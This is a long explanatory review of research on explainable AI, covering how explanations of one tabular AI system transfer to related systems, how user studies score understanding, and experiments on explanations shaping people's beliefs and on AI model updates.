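The disease systems use data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). Wang and colleagues selected a roughly balanced sample of records from 2005 to 2015. The sample's average blood sugar is 6.4 percent, just below the 6.5 percent at which doctors usually diagnose diabetes, so the "average patient" is less healthy than most Americans.

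This affects the baselines, and therefore the error from reusing old factors. If the population's average blood sugar were 5.7 percent and nothing else differed, the two explainers' baselines would be about 9 points apart instead of 22. The diabetes explainer would then seem a much better guide to heart disease, even though no factor had changed.

The pollution systems use hourly measurements from several monitoring sites in Beijing. One neural network predicts both particle sizes, while the pairs with different attributes use a separate network for each set of attributes.

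Wang and colleagues compared explainers fitted separately with explainers fitted together to see how much fidelity is lost in getting the shorter list of changes. They measured fidelity as R², the share of variation captured. They also trained linear models of both types on the real outcomes to see how well they could replace the AI.

| Prediction | Fidelity, separate | Fidelity, together | As a predictor, separate | As a predictor, together | Neural network |
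|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.72 | 0.72 | 79.7% | 78.2% | 83.1% |
| Heart disease | 0.74 | 0.74 | 73.9% | 70.5% | 74.3% |
| PM2.5 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| PM10 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

(The last three columns give the percentage of people classified correctly for the diseases and R² for the pollutants.)

The linked models lose almost nothing as explanations, even in the pairs with different attributes, where fidelity falls by at most 0.01. The linked models do predict noticeably worse on heart disease, with a drop of 3.4 percentage points. This drop may exaggerate the effect of linking, because the researchers switched to a different measure of error for the diseases but kept the same λ, so the penalty may have carried more weight.

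Bo and colleagues found that linking explainers lost more accuracy for houses. A single explainer for all houses missed the AI's price by $68,400 on average, compared with $48,500 for two separate explainers and $53,800 for two linked ones. Linking therefore lost about a quarter of the improvement gained by treating large houses separately. It lost very little in their tests on heart disease and the fuel economy of cars.

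Simpler changes reduce fidelity so little that users can benefit from them, but this is also a reason for caution. If two explainers fit the diabetes scores equally well but disagree about whether chest pain raises or lowers them, we can't tell from the fit which is right. This can happen because the attributes overlap enough that one factor can rise while others fall to compensate. A user who learns that chest pain matters "1.8 times more" for heart disease is therefore learning about one of several pairs of explainers that describe the AI about equally well. Refitting the explainers on different samples of patients could show which scales are stable and so worth memorizing.

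### Combining changes and allowing curves

Two systems may differ in more than one way. Wang and colleagues give the example of osteoporosis risk in underweight patients and diabetes risk in overweight ones, where both the decision and the cases change. Affine transformations are convenient here, because applying one after another gives a third. If the first uses A₁ and b₁ and the second uses A₂ and b₂, the result is

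w_T = A₂A₁ w_O + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

The order of the steps matters, because adding 5 to a factor of 10 and then doubling gives 30, while doubling first gives 25. Wang and colleagues suggest converting the attributes first, then changing the decision and finally adjusting for special cases, or trying each order and keeping the one with the lowest total loss. Combining an addition with a scale also solves the problem of the zero factor, but a user would have to follow a conversion, a multiplication and an addition for the same attribute. The researchers haven't tested this with users and think it might suit expert analysts.

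A harder limitation is that AI systems often aren't linear. The effect of BMI on risk might be flat up to some point and then rise steeply, which no single factor can describe. One solution is to divide the cases into groups and fit a straight line in each, as Bo and colleagues do. Another is to relate local explanations. These often come from LIME, which fits a linear model to the AI's outputs for similar cases. *TransLIME* (Raza, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies transfer learning to LIME for models that use tables of data. Wang and colleagues warn that the neighbourhood of similar cases may have to shrink, because the straight-line approximation now has to hold for the relationship between the systems as well as for each system.

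The third option is to replace each factor with a curve. The contribution of BMI becomes some function of BMI, and the target domain either adds a second curve to it or multiplies it by a second curve. Addition works for any pair of curves. Multiplication has the zero problem again, and here it is harder to avoid. If the old curve crosses zero at a BMI of 25 and the new one crosses at 28, no multiplier can give the right answer at 25, and near 25 the multiplier becomes enormous. This doesn't happen with straight lines, since both contributions are zero at the average. Wang and colleagues give formulas for curves but haven't tested them.

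### Where the method stops

All of this assumes a small table of attributes that people understand. Wang and colleagues don't propose the method for images, sound or language, where a system may have thousands of inputs that mean nothing on their own. The method could perhaps apply to a skin-cancer system if another program first turned the image into a few concepts, such as how irregular a mole's border is. Wang and colleagues also exclude reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and generative AI, whose outputs are too complex and variable to explain with a list of factors.

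*Do Explanations Generalize across Large Reasoning Models?* studies transfer in another way, by giving one language model the reasoning that another has written out. The reasoning can carry over, but how well it does depends heavily on the models involved. Because the explanation is a text given to a second AI, the results don't show whether a person could make the same transfer.

Even with tables, an explainer can be faithful to an AI that has learned a false pattern. If the patients with high blood sugar in the training data happened to have healthy hearts for an unrelated reason, the AI could reproduce that coincidence, and the explainer would include it in the explanation. Wang and colleagues point out that joint fitting makes this worse, because a false pattern in one domain can distort the factors in the other. A doctor might notice that a scale contradicts medical knowledge, and might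 then stop trusting the whole explanation. A user without that knowledge would learn the false change as readily as a true one.

The systems in these tests were also unusually well matched. Each pair came from a single dataset, and in the disease and particle pairs one network made both predictions, so the two outputs shared most of its internal settings. Two products from different companies, with different training data and different definitions of "high blood pressure", would probably have less in common. The formulas would still relate their explainers, but the list of changes could be almost as long as the second explanation.

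## How user studies measure understanding across two systems

Wang and colleagues tested their method with people in two experiments. In the task experiment, the decision changes, from diabetes to heart disease or from PM2.5 to PM10. In the attributes experiment, the decision stays the same but the attributes change; for example, weight and height replace BMI. They did not test a change in the cases alone, because Bo and colleagues had already done so with house prices. They adapted the procedure for both experiments from that earlier study.

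### Four ways to explain the second system

Every participant gets factors for the original domain. The groups differ in what they see when a case comes from the target domain. If PM2.5 is the original domain, the four conditions are:

| Condition | What participants see for a PM10 case |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The attribute values only |
| Original factors | The factors for PM2.5 |
| Separate target factors | The factors for PM10, with no link to PM2.5 |
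| Transferable XAI | The factors for PM2.5, how each one changes, and the resulting factors for PM10 |

The attributes experiment leaves out the original-factors condition because participants would need the patient's BMI to use the BMI factor. The target system doesn't have the patient's BMI, and the researchers regard supplying it as an information leak.

Wang and colleagues randomly assign each participant to a condition, an application (health or pollution) and one of the two domains as the original. Randomizing the original domain matters because diabetes might be easier to learn than heart disease. Together, the three assignments split the participants into small groups. The 400 people in the task experiment form 16 groups of about 25, and the 222 in the attributes experiment form 12 groups of about 18.

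The tutorial introduces both systems and the trials then mix them at random, so participants don't learn the "original" system well before they meet the other. A doctor who has used a diabetes tool for years before starting to use a new one for heart disease would probably have stronger habits than these participants. The experiments may therefore understate how much people overgeneralize at work.

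The experiments also have no group that learns only the target domain, so they can show which explanation of a second system works best, but not whether knowing the first system helped or hurt.

It's less clear what the original-factors group knew. This group and the separate-factors group had the same tutorial page, where they read that the explainer uses different factors for each pollutant. The page also appears to show both sets of factors. If it does, the original-factors group had seen the PM10 factors at least once, and some of what they got right about PM10 could have come from memory.

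### What happens in a trial

In the tutorial, participants learn to read the tables, are asked not to take notes, and finish by answering screening questions. In the study by Bo and colleagues, 160 people passed a similar screening and 336 failed. Wang and colleagues report only how many passed. Both sets of results describe people who are fairly comfortable with numbers and who may be only a minority of those who took the screening.

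Each participant then completes 20 trials, and each trial has three pages. On the test page, participants see the attribute values for a case but no factors. They can type in any factors they remember, and the interface calculates the total. They then use two sliders to estimate the explainer's output and the AI's output.

The explanation page adds the factors and calculations that the participant's condition allows. Participants estimate the AI's output again, but not the explainer's.

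On the learning page, participants compare their answers with the real outputs. In the paper's example, the explainer gives 273 for PM10 in a particular hour and the AI gives 300. The participant had guessed 290 for the explainer and 419 for the AI, then lowered the guess for the AI to 274 after seeing the explanation. The page marks 290 and 274 as correct, because each is within 10 percent of the corresponding output, and marks 419 as wrong.

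The first six trials also include reflection questions, such as which attribute matters most in this case and whether the explainer is likely to be above or below the AI. After the last trial, participants answer questions about how the factors differ between the domains, try to recall the factors, and rate the explanations.

Participants therefore keep learning while they are being tested. Even someone with no explanation for PM10 can learn from the review that their answers are consistently too low. Bo and colleagues allow for this by including the trial number in their statistical analysis, but the analysis Wang and colleagues report does not. The first few target cases should show most clearly what people carry over without help, but Wang and colleagues' scores combine these early guesses with later skill.

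### How close an answer is to the explainer

Wang and colleagues score decision faithfulness, their main measure, by calculating its opposite:

log unfaithfulness = log |participant's estimate − explainer's output|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the error counts. In the tutorial's worked hour, for which the previous section derived explainer outputs of 364 for PM2.5 and 395 for PM10, an answer of 390 for PM10 has an error of 5 and a score of ln 5 = 1.61. An answer of 370 has an error of 25 and a score of 3.22. (The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. These are natural logarithms, and another base would only rescale them.)

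The researchers take logarithms of the errors because a few participants make very large ones that would dominate an ordinary average. On this scale, halving an error always improves the score by 0.69, whether the error falls from 100 to 50 or from 2 to 1. A fall from 2 to 1 makes no practical difference to anyone reading an air-quality forecast, so we have to convert a gain back into micrograms or risk points before we can judge whether it matters.

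A more serious concern is that the researchers seem to score participants' estimates of the AI by their distance from the explainer's output. Their analysis covers answers from both before and after participants see the explanation, but the explanation page asks only about the AI. For the hour used in the tutorial, the AI gives 414 for PM10 and the explainer gives 395. A participant who copies the explainer's 395 would get the best possible score, while one who correctly answers 414 would have an error of 19. An attentive participant could learn to adjust for the difference, because the AI's output is higher than the explainer's in all four worked predictions that the paper prints for this pair.

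Bo and colleagues measured these separately. They scored people's estimates of the explainer against the explainer, and their estimates of the AI against the AI, both before and after people saw the explanation. Wang and colleagues collected the same three answers, so they could have reported how well people predict the AI itself, which users of a real system would want to know.

Forward simulation, which tests whether people can predict a system's output, covers only part of what people mean by understanding. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes that researchers treat understanding as a set of abilities, grouped into recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. In the paper's example of an AI system that ranks job applicants, a rejected applicant wants to know why they were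 rejected, and a developer wants to know how the code produces the ranking. Neither would gain much from being able to predict the next applicant's rank.

### Which explainer an answer fits

An answer can be wrong because the participant used the other domain's factors or for some unrelated reason. Wang and colleagues try to separate these with a second measure:

log weight of advice = log |estimate − output of the other domain's explainer| − log |estimate − output of the right explainer|

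The score is positive when the answer is closer to the right explainer's output and negative when it's closer to the other's. In the PM10 case, an answer of 390 is 26 away from the PM2.5 output and 5 away from the PM10 output, so it scores ln(26/5) = 1.65. An answer of 370 scores ln(6/25) = −1.43. The table also includes less clear-cut answers.

| Answer for PM10 | Distance from 395 (right) | Distance from 364 (other) | Log unfaithfulness | Log weight of advice |
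|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95 | 64 | 4.55 | −0.39 |
| 370 | 25 | 6 | 3.22 | −1.43 |
| 390 | 5 | 26 | 1.61 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 5 | 36 | 1.61 | 1.97 |
| 426 | 31 | 62 | 3.43 | 0.69 |
| 600 | 205 | 236 | 5.32 | 0.14 |

A strongly negative score is good evidence of overgeneralization, because only answers close to the wrong explainer's output get one. Positive scores are harder to interpret. A participant who answers 426 is as far from the right answer as one who repeats the PM2.5 output, but gets a positive score because the error is in the opposite direction. Guesses that are far too high or far too low score near zero.

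The two measures also overlap. The second term of the weight of advice is the log unfaithfulness, so anything that brings answers closer to the right explainer will usually improve both. If an explanation does better on both, the results aren't two independent pieces of evidence.

We may learn very little from the measure in the attributes experiment. Both explainers estimate the same quantity for the same case, so their outputs should be close. Suppose the right explainer gives 303 and the other gives 300. An answer of 302 scores 0.69 and an answer of 301 scores −0.69, although a difference of 1 is not evidence that the two participants understood the system differently. Wang and colleagues account for the gap between the explainers only by dividing cases into those above and below the median gap.

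The name "weight of advice" comes from a different kind of study. In the usual design, a person makes an estimate, receives someone else's estimate as advice and then gives a final answer. The weight is the share of the distance that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Wang and colleagues cite *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) for their measure. The meta-analysis combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested the advice would be poor, 37 percent when the description was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested the advice would be good.

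The version in Wang and colleagues doesn't include a participant's first estimate, so it can't show whether an explanation changed anyone's mind. Someone who answers 390 from what they already know about air pollution gets the same score as someone who would have said 300 but changed to 390 after seeing the factors. Their procedure does collect the numbers needed for the usual measure, though. The participant in the printed example moved from 419 to 274 after seeing an explainer that gives 273, which is a weight of (274 − 419)/(273 − 419), or 0.99. Reporting this weight for all participants would have shown how much they relied on each kind of explanation.

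### Remembering the factors

After the trials, participants type in the factors for both domains. The researchers score each one by its percentage error and then take the logarithm:

percentage error = |recalled factor − actual factor| / |actual factor| × 100

A factor of 0.3 recalled as 0.5 is a 67 percent error. Percentage errors can be compared across factors of very different sizes, but they don't show how much each mistake affects the estimate. For the hour used in the tutorial, a 67 percent error in the carbon monoxide factor would change the PM2.5 estimate by about 100 micrograms, while the same percentage error in the wind speed factor would change it by no more than 0.1 micrograms.

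Rounding could also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Participants see a carbon monoxide factor of 0.04, but the exact value is about 0.036. If the researchers score against the exact value, a participant who remembers the displayed number perfectly is about 12 percent off, which is outside the survey's 10 percent tolerance.

The score for a mix-up also depends on its direction. The factor for blood sugar is 15 for diabetes and −3 for heart disease. A participant who answers 15 when asked about heart disease has an error of 600 percent, while one who answers −3 when asked about diabetes has an error of 120 percent. Entering zero gives an error of 100 percent in either case.

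The no-explanation group never sees any factors for the target domain, so "recall" isn't quite the right word for what its members do. They have to work out the factors from the review pages, guess them or reuse those from the original domain. A group that saw the factors may score better mainly because its members remember what they read.

### Remembering how the factors changed

In the task experiment, participants also say how each factor in the target domain compares with the original one. They choose from five levels: more than 1.5 times smaller, up to 1.5 times smaller, similar, up to 1.5 times bigger, and more than 1.5 times bigger. The researchers number these levels from −2 to 2 and count how many levels each answer is from the correct one. For example, age matters 1.6 times more for heart disease than for diabetes, so an answer of "similar" is two levels off. Participants separately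 say whether the two factors have the same or opposite signs.

Participants can do well on these questions without learning anything. None of the pollution factors changes sign, so a participant who assumes everything works the same way gets every direction right. If they also answer "similar" throughout, they are wrong by only half a level on average. For the diseases, a participant who makes the same assumption gets five of the six directions right and misses only blood sugar, which causes most of the harm when people reuse the diabetes factors. An average across attributes can therefore look good even if participants have missed the only change that could seriously mislead them.

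The questions also favor the participants who saw Transferable XAI's explanations. Its display shows "1.1 X Bigger" next to a factor, and the matching answer is "1X-1.5X Bigger". Participants who saw separate factors have to remember both numbers and divide one by the other. It's reasonable to check that people noticed these relations, since the method is meant to convey them, but a better score doesn't show that they can use the relations to make a prediction.

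For the attributes experiment, the researchers replace these questions with a grid that pairs every attribute in one system with every attribute in the other. Participants rate each of the 25 pairs from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the score is again the number of levels between their answer and the actual relation. The correct answer is easy to see for weight and BMI, but harder for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide. The survey's introduction describes both gases as products of burning fuel, so a participant might sensibly conclude that they rise together. But an attribute that both systems share should mostly convert to itself, so the entry linking the two gases in the conversion matrix should be close to zero. If the researchers take the correct answers from the matrix, they will count the participant's answer as an error.

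Finally, participants rate how helpful the explanation was, how easy it was to use and how clearly it related the two domains, on a scale from −3 to 3. Bo and colleagues found that the answers to nearly all their rating questions were correlated, and averaged them into one score. Such ratings may reflect how much participants liked the interface overall more than how they judged any particular feature. They are also weak evidence of understanding, because readers can be overconfident, as Xuan and colleagues found.

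### What the tolerance, the calculator and the bonus can hide

If a participant repeats the PM2.5 output for PM10 in the hour used in the tutorial, the learning page would mark the answer correct, because it is only 8 percent too low. The two explainers differ by about 30 micrograms, so repeating the PM2.5 answer should pass whenever the PM10 output is above roughly 300. The same can happen with the diseases, as it would for the 50-year-old in the earlier table.

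The researchers' measures still record these errors because they use the exact distance. But participants have just read that the answer was right, so they have little reason to look for what changed. Choosing more cases where the old factors clearly fail would give participants a better chance to learn the difference and make overgeneralization easier to detect.

A relative tolerance is also much stricter for low scores than for high ones. It allows an error of 8 points when the right answer is 80, but only about 1 point when it is 11. The AI gives the 50-year-old a score of 11 and the explainer gives 14, so a participant who reproduces the explainer's score exactly and submits it as the AI's is off by 27 percent.

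The interface prevents most arithmetic mistakes. Once a participant has typed in the factors, it multiplies them by the attribute values and adds up the results, so the estimate is largely a second test of memory. With Transferable XAI, the interface also multiplies each original factor by its scale. That extra multiplication is one of the method's main difficulties for someone working in their head, so the experiments probably make it look easier to use than it would be without a calculator.

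Participants earn £7.00 plus £0.03 for each accurate estimate, up to £1.80, which is consistent with three estimates in each of 20 trials. They can earn up to £1.10 more depending on how well they recall the factors and relations. The typical bonus in the task experiment was £1.24. The main measure concerns the explainer, but two of the three paid estimates in each trial concern the AI, so participants who want the bonus have a reason to depart from the explainer when they expect it to be wrong.

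Wang and colleagues acknowledge that paying participants for accuracy makes them think harder than they normally would, and that their method may be less effective without the payment. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. All groups have the same incentive, but careful reading helps more with a complicated explanation than with a simple one, so any advantage of Transferable XAI could shrink or disappear among people in a hurry.

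It is also unclear how much help participants had. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for online studies, but a footnote about the attributes interface describes the main studies as face-to-face, with experimenters available to give minor clarifications. If the footnote is accurate, people who use the conversion matrix without help may find it harder than these participants did.

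### What a test of overreliance would need

None of these measures compares a participant's answer with the patient's real diagnosis or the pollution the monitoring station recorded. An experiment scored this way can detect overgeneralization but not overreliance. To detect overreliance, it needs trials on which the AI is wrong, and participants have to make a judgment about the patient instead of predicting a score.

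The data for such a test already exist. The health records include the true outcomes, and the neural network misclassifies about a quarter of people for heart disease. If half of the 20 trials concerned heart disease and were chosen at random, each participant would see only two or three errors, so the researchers would have to include more deliberately. They would also need trials on which the AI is right, because a person who rejects every prediction would otherwise seem to have excellent judgment.

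Participants could first judge whether the patient has heart disease, then see the AI's output and give a final answer, with a bonus for diagnosing the patient correctly. Changing a correct answer to an incorrect one would indicate overreliance. To test whether earlier learning contributes to overreliance, the experiment should compare people who had already learned the diabetes system with people who started with the heart disease system.

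Bo and colleagues considered adding a decision task but decided against it. They worried that people differ in what they already know and in what they want from a decision, that tired participants would complete fewer trials, and that people might confuse the explainer's estimate with the AI's. Random assignment would balance the differences in knowledge and goals between large groups. Fatigue and confusion are harder to avoid in a survey that already takes more than an hour.

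It would also matter which cases the AI gets wrong, because overgeneralization can lead people to reject a bad output. Suppose the AI, like the explainer, gives a heart disease score of 26 to the patient from the first section, whose blood sugar is 8.4 percent. A user who still relies on the diabetes factors expects 84 and may well distrust the lower number. If the patient does have heart disease, that user is right to reject the output, but for the wrong reason. The test would therefore need some wrong outputs that match what the diabetes factors suggest and some that contradict it.

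## Experiments in which people decide without the AI that taught them

Wang and colleagues had participants predict what an AI or its explainer would output. At work, people also use what they learned from an AI to make their own decisions, sometimes after losing access to it and sometimes about cases it never covered. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested both situations in *Expl(AI)ned*. In each of their two studies, one group saw an AI's predictions and another saw the same predictions with explanations, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of the explanations.

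### Lending to strangers

In the first study, 607 people recruited online played an investor. In each round they had 10 units of money, which they could keep or invest with a borrower. The investor ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, so investing paid off on average whenever the chance of repayment was above 50 percent. The borrowers were 50 people who had decided in an earlier study whether to repay. Investors saw ten facts about each one: seven personality traits, such as competitiveness and patience, plus gender and whether the person had younger or older siblings.

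Everyone first made decisions about ten borrowers alone. They then made 20 decisions about new borrowers with the help of an AI that predicted whether each would repay. About half of them, 301 people, also saw a LIME explanation of each prediction, with a green bar for every trait that counted towards repayment, a red bar for every trait that counted against it, and longer bars for stronger effects. Finally, everyone decided about the first ten borrowers again without the AI and without being told that they were the same people. Participants didn't learn whether any borrower had repaid until the end.

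The table gives the percentage of decisions that earned the investor the most money.

| Group | Before, alone | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3 | 63.1 | 62.7 |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7 | 57.5 | 56.5 |

The explanations made people's decisions worse, even after the AI was taken away. The lasting effect was probably smaller than the last column suggests, because the figure of 62.7 is inconsistent with other figures in the paper. Bauer and colleagues also report that this group was right about 57.2 percent of the most competitive borrowers and 62.8 percent of the others. The most competitive made up 38 percent of the 50 borrowers, so the overall figure should be about 60.7. The same calculation for the other group gives 56.5, which matches the table. A regression in their online appendix also implies a gap of about 4 percentage points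 between the groups, not 6.

With the AI present, most of the harm came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers, whose explanations had the longest red bars. When the AI predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, people who saw explanations refused to invest 46.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.2 percent for people who saw only the prediction. The red bar seems to have led people to count the borrower's competitiveness twice, since the AI had already taken it into account when it predicted repayment.

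The habit persisted in the final ten decisions, when people who had seen explanations invested with 44.7 percent of the most competitive borrowers and the other group invested with 54.7 percent. The two groups treated the remaining borrowers in almost the same way.

### A factor without its baseline

The most competitive borrowers in this study repaid 77.4 percent of the time, and the others 79.8 percent. These similar rates don't show that the explanations taught people something false, because the most competitive group had only about 19 borrowers. In a sample that small, a real difference of 10 or 20 points could easily fail to show up. The AI had learned from 1,054 other people, and competitive people may well be less likely to repay in general.

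Refusing to invest with them would still be a mistake. If their true repayment rate were 20 points lower than everyone else's, it would be about 60 percent, which is above the break-even point. Participants couldn't see that nearly four in five borrowers repaid, because the bars had no numbers and showed only how each trait moved the prediction. Someone who invested every time would have done better than either group, and better than the AI, which was right 69 percent of the time.

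This also means that anything that made people more cautious would have lowered their scores. A fairer measure of what they learned is the average of the percentage of repaying borrowers they trusted and the percentage of other borrowers they refused. Guessing gives 50 percent on this measure however cautious someone is. People who saw explanations went from 53 percent before the AI to 52 percent afterwards, while those who saw only predictions went from 54 to 55. The AI could tell the two kinds of borrower apart much better than that, so there was something to learn from it, but neither group learned much.

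### Which beliefs the explanations changed

Bauer and colleagues estimated how strongly each trait influenced people's decisions. Agreeableness, which the AI barely used, initially had the most influence, with a weight of 0.085 among people who would later see explanations. Its weight dropped to 0.009 while the explanations were on the screen and rose back to 0.078 once they were gone. The weight for competitiveness went from −0.035 before people used the AI to −0.087 afterwards, and the weight for patience went from 0.037 to 0.059. In both cases, people already believed what the explanations showed and came to believe it more strongly.

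Bauer and colleagues see this as a sign of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to accept evidence that supports one's existing beliefs and discount evidence against them. The first study can't establish that, because competitiveness and patience also had the most prominent bars, and long bars are easier to remember than very short ones. Participants also didn't keep all their old beliefs, since openness had a small positive weight at first and none at the end. The researchers suggest that people focused their limited attention on a few traits.

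The second study measured beliefs directly. Its 153 participants worked in German real estate and had an average of 13.8 years of experience. They priced apartments that differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the district's share of Green Party voters (low, average or high). For four apartments, the experts used sliders to say how many euros per square metre each attribute added or took away. They then priced eight others, and finally repeated the slider task for the first four without help.

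One group priced the eight apartments without an AI, one saw an AI's predictions, and one saw the predictions with SHAP values. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the apartment's attributes. For example, a value of 500 for a balcony means the balcony raises that apartment's predicted price by €500.

Experts who saw only predictions changed their beliefs by an average of €165, compared with €166 for those who had no AI and €299 for those who saw explanations. Each additional €100 in the SHAP value an expert saw was associated with a final belief about €25 higher than in the group without AI. A prediction alone apparently doesn't teach people how the attributes matter, even when they are experienced enough to guess.

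### How solid is the confirmation bias?

To test for confirmation bias, Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming if it had the same sign as the expert's earlier belief. Under this loose definition, an expert who thinks that many Green voters add €200 and then reads that they add €650 counts as confirmed, although the second figure is more than three times the first. The appendix therefore repeats the analysis with a stricter definition, in which the explanation must be closer to the earlier belief than both zero and the nearer end of the slider are.

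The table shows how many euros the final belief rose for each additional €100 in the explanation. "Confident" beliefs are those the expert rated at least 4 out of 5.

| Beliefs | Same sign: contradicted | Same sign: confirmed | Stricter: contradicted | Stricter: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 47 | 40 | 27 |
| Less confident | 34 | 45 | 42 | 10 |
| Confident | 15 | 45 | 25 | 48 |

Under the loose definition, experts learned about 50% more from explanations that confirmed their beliefs than from those that didn't. Under the stricter one, the overall gap (40 versus 27) could be due to chance, and the difference reverses for less confident beliefs. Only the result for confident beliefs holds under both definitions, and it rests on 222 beliefs from at most 59 experts. The safest reading is that people resist explanations that contradict something they feel sure of, a narrower claim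 than the paper's abstract makes.

This resistance also may not be a bias. Bauer and colleagues argue that a rational learner would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it fits their beliefs, which is true if the learner already knows how reliable the source is. These experts knew that the AI could explain over 70 percent of the variation in prices, but they had no feedback on its answers and no independent evidence about its explanations. Someone with good reasons for a belief can sensibly treat an explanation that contradicts it as more likely to be wrong. To tell stubbornness from good judgment, we would need to know which of the confident beliefs were correct.

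The researchers worry that confirmation bias could divide people further. In their example, recruiters who already think women are less productive become more certain after seeing explanations that agree with them, while other recruiters ignore the same explanations. But in the results, even confident experts moved some distance towards explanations that contradicted them, so two experts who started on opposite sides would usually end up closer together. The danger in the hiring example is more that everyone moves towards a discriminatory explanation, some faster than others.

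### Pricing an apartment in Chemnitz

After the slider task, each expert priced one last apartment without an AI prediction or any other help. It was in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market, and the AI had no data from there. This tested spillover between domains.

The explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne had shown a high share of Green voters adding about €652 per square metre and a low share subtracting about €613, a difference of €1,265. The next table gives the average estimates for Chemnitz in the same unit.

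| Group | Few Green voters | Many Green voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,752 | 5,231 | 479 |
| Predictions only | 5,141 | 4,600 | −541 |
| Predictions and explanations | 3,140 | 6,092 | 2,952 |

Experts who had seen explanations relied much more on Green voters than the other groups did. All three groups estimated prices far below €9,600, the average they had seen for similar apartments in Germany's largest cities. The experts therefore seem to have adjusted the baseline for Chemnitz but kept relying on Green voters as a factor.

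They also appear to have exaggerated it. The €2,952 difference is more than twice the one in the explanations, which were for cities where apartments cost about twice as much. Much of the excess is probably noise, since each expert priced only one Chemnitz apartment and each average comes from roughly 15 to 20 people. In the researchers' regression, explanations lowered estimates by €1,902 where there were few Green voters and raised them by €1,742 where there were many. Both figures have a margin of error of more than €1,700, and the second is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. These results are compatible with the experts having carried over the €613 and €652 exactly.

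Some evidence suggests that changed beliefs caused the shift. The effect is large among experts who had changed their minds a lot about Green voters and close to zero among the rest. But the researchers didn't randomize who changed their minds, so the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read. They found no clear spillover for having a balcony, the other attribute that varied in Chemnitz.

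Bauer and colleagues compared the experts' estimates with the actual listing prices and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. They still call the carry-over overgeneralization and say that the learned pattern doesn't exist in the second market. As evidence, they report that the most important predictors of price in Frankfurt and Cologne differ considerably from those in Chemnitz. But the paper doesn't report whether the share of Green voters has a weaker effect in Chemnitz, no effect or the opposite effect. If districts with many Green voters are somewhat more expensive there too, some of the carry-over was correct.

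The experiment therefore shows an influence on the experts, which could be good or bad. It found no difference in accuracy, but this is not very reassuring, because with only one estimate from each expert it could easily have missed one. A stronger test would have each expert price several apartments in two new cities, one where the old factor affects prices in the same way and one where its effect reverses. Useful learning should improve the estimates in the first city, and overgeneralization should make them worse in the second.

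The Chemnitz test also doesn't involve a second AI system, so it doesn't test moving from one system to another. It shows what expectations people might bring to a new AI. An expert who expects Green voters to matter a great deal could misread a Chemnitz system that ignores them, or could learn from its explanation that they don't matter there. According to the results for confident beliefs, the surer the expert has become, the less likely they are to learn this.

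### Using explanations to teach

Some researchers want people to retain what an AI teaches them after they stop using it. Novices in fields such as medicine learn much of what they need by working alongside experts, whose time is expensive. In *Transferring Domain Knowledge with (X)AI-Based Learning Systems*, Spitzer, Kühl and colleagues (2024) trained an AI on experts' past decisions and used it to teach novices through examples with explanations. The title refers to transfer from experts to novices, not from one AI system to another.

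In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, 249 participants learned a classification task set in mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast. The researchers report that the novices learned from the system, and that how much they learned depended on their *cognitive style*, the way a person prefers to take in and process information. In a related exploratory study, Spitzer and co-workers found that novices' performance rose as the study went on. This is consistent with novices learning from the system, though people often improve with practice whether or not they see explanations.

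This result may differ from that of the investment game because the explanations served different purposes. Staying within one task can't explain the difference, since people in the investment game also returned to the same task and did worse. In the mammography study, the explanations accompanied examples chosen for teaching, whereas in the investment game they accompanied predictions that people could follow without understanding them. A participant in the game who noticed one long red bar had no way to find out that it was misleading. Bauer and colleagues deliberately left out feedback, partly because people don't get it quickly for many real decisions. Their results may therefore apply more to people who learn from an AI while working than to people who study with one.

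The learners also differ. The real-estate experts resisted explanations mainly where they felt sure of themselves, and novices should have few firm beliefs. This would make them easier to teach, but also easier to mislead. An AI trained on expert decisions learns the experts' mistakes along with their skill, and a novice is unlikely to notice the mistakes. If researchers score novices by how often they agree with the experts, they will count copied mistakes as learning. For mammograms, they could avoid this by testing novices on cases where a biopsy or later examinations have established the diagnosis.

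## Experiments in which the AI model is updated

Developers often retrain an AI system on new data and replace the old version. The cases, the decision and the attributes stay the same, so the domain, as defined so far, doesn't change. But the new model may weigh the attributes differently and make different mistakes, so its users are in much the same position as someone who moves from diabetes cases to heart disease cases. They may also get less warning, because the product keeps the same name and screen.

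### When a more accurate AI lowers the score

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95 percent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 percent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Her decisions about these patients may get worse even though the AI is more accurate overall.

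The researchers tested this with a game. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so workers could learn only when to trust Marvin, not how to judge the objects. Marvin's mistakes followed a rule based on the objects' visible features. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else.

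Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also choose "compute", which always found the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first, so a worker who accepted all of Marvin's advice would break even on average. Workers had to find the rule to make money.

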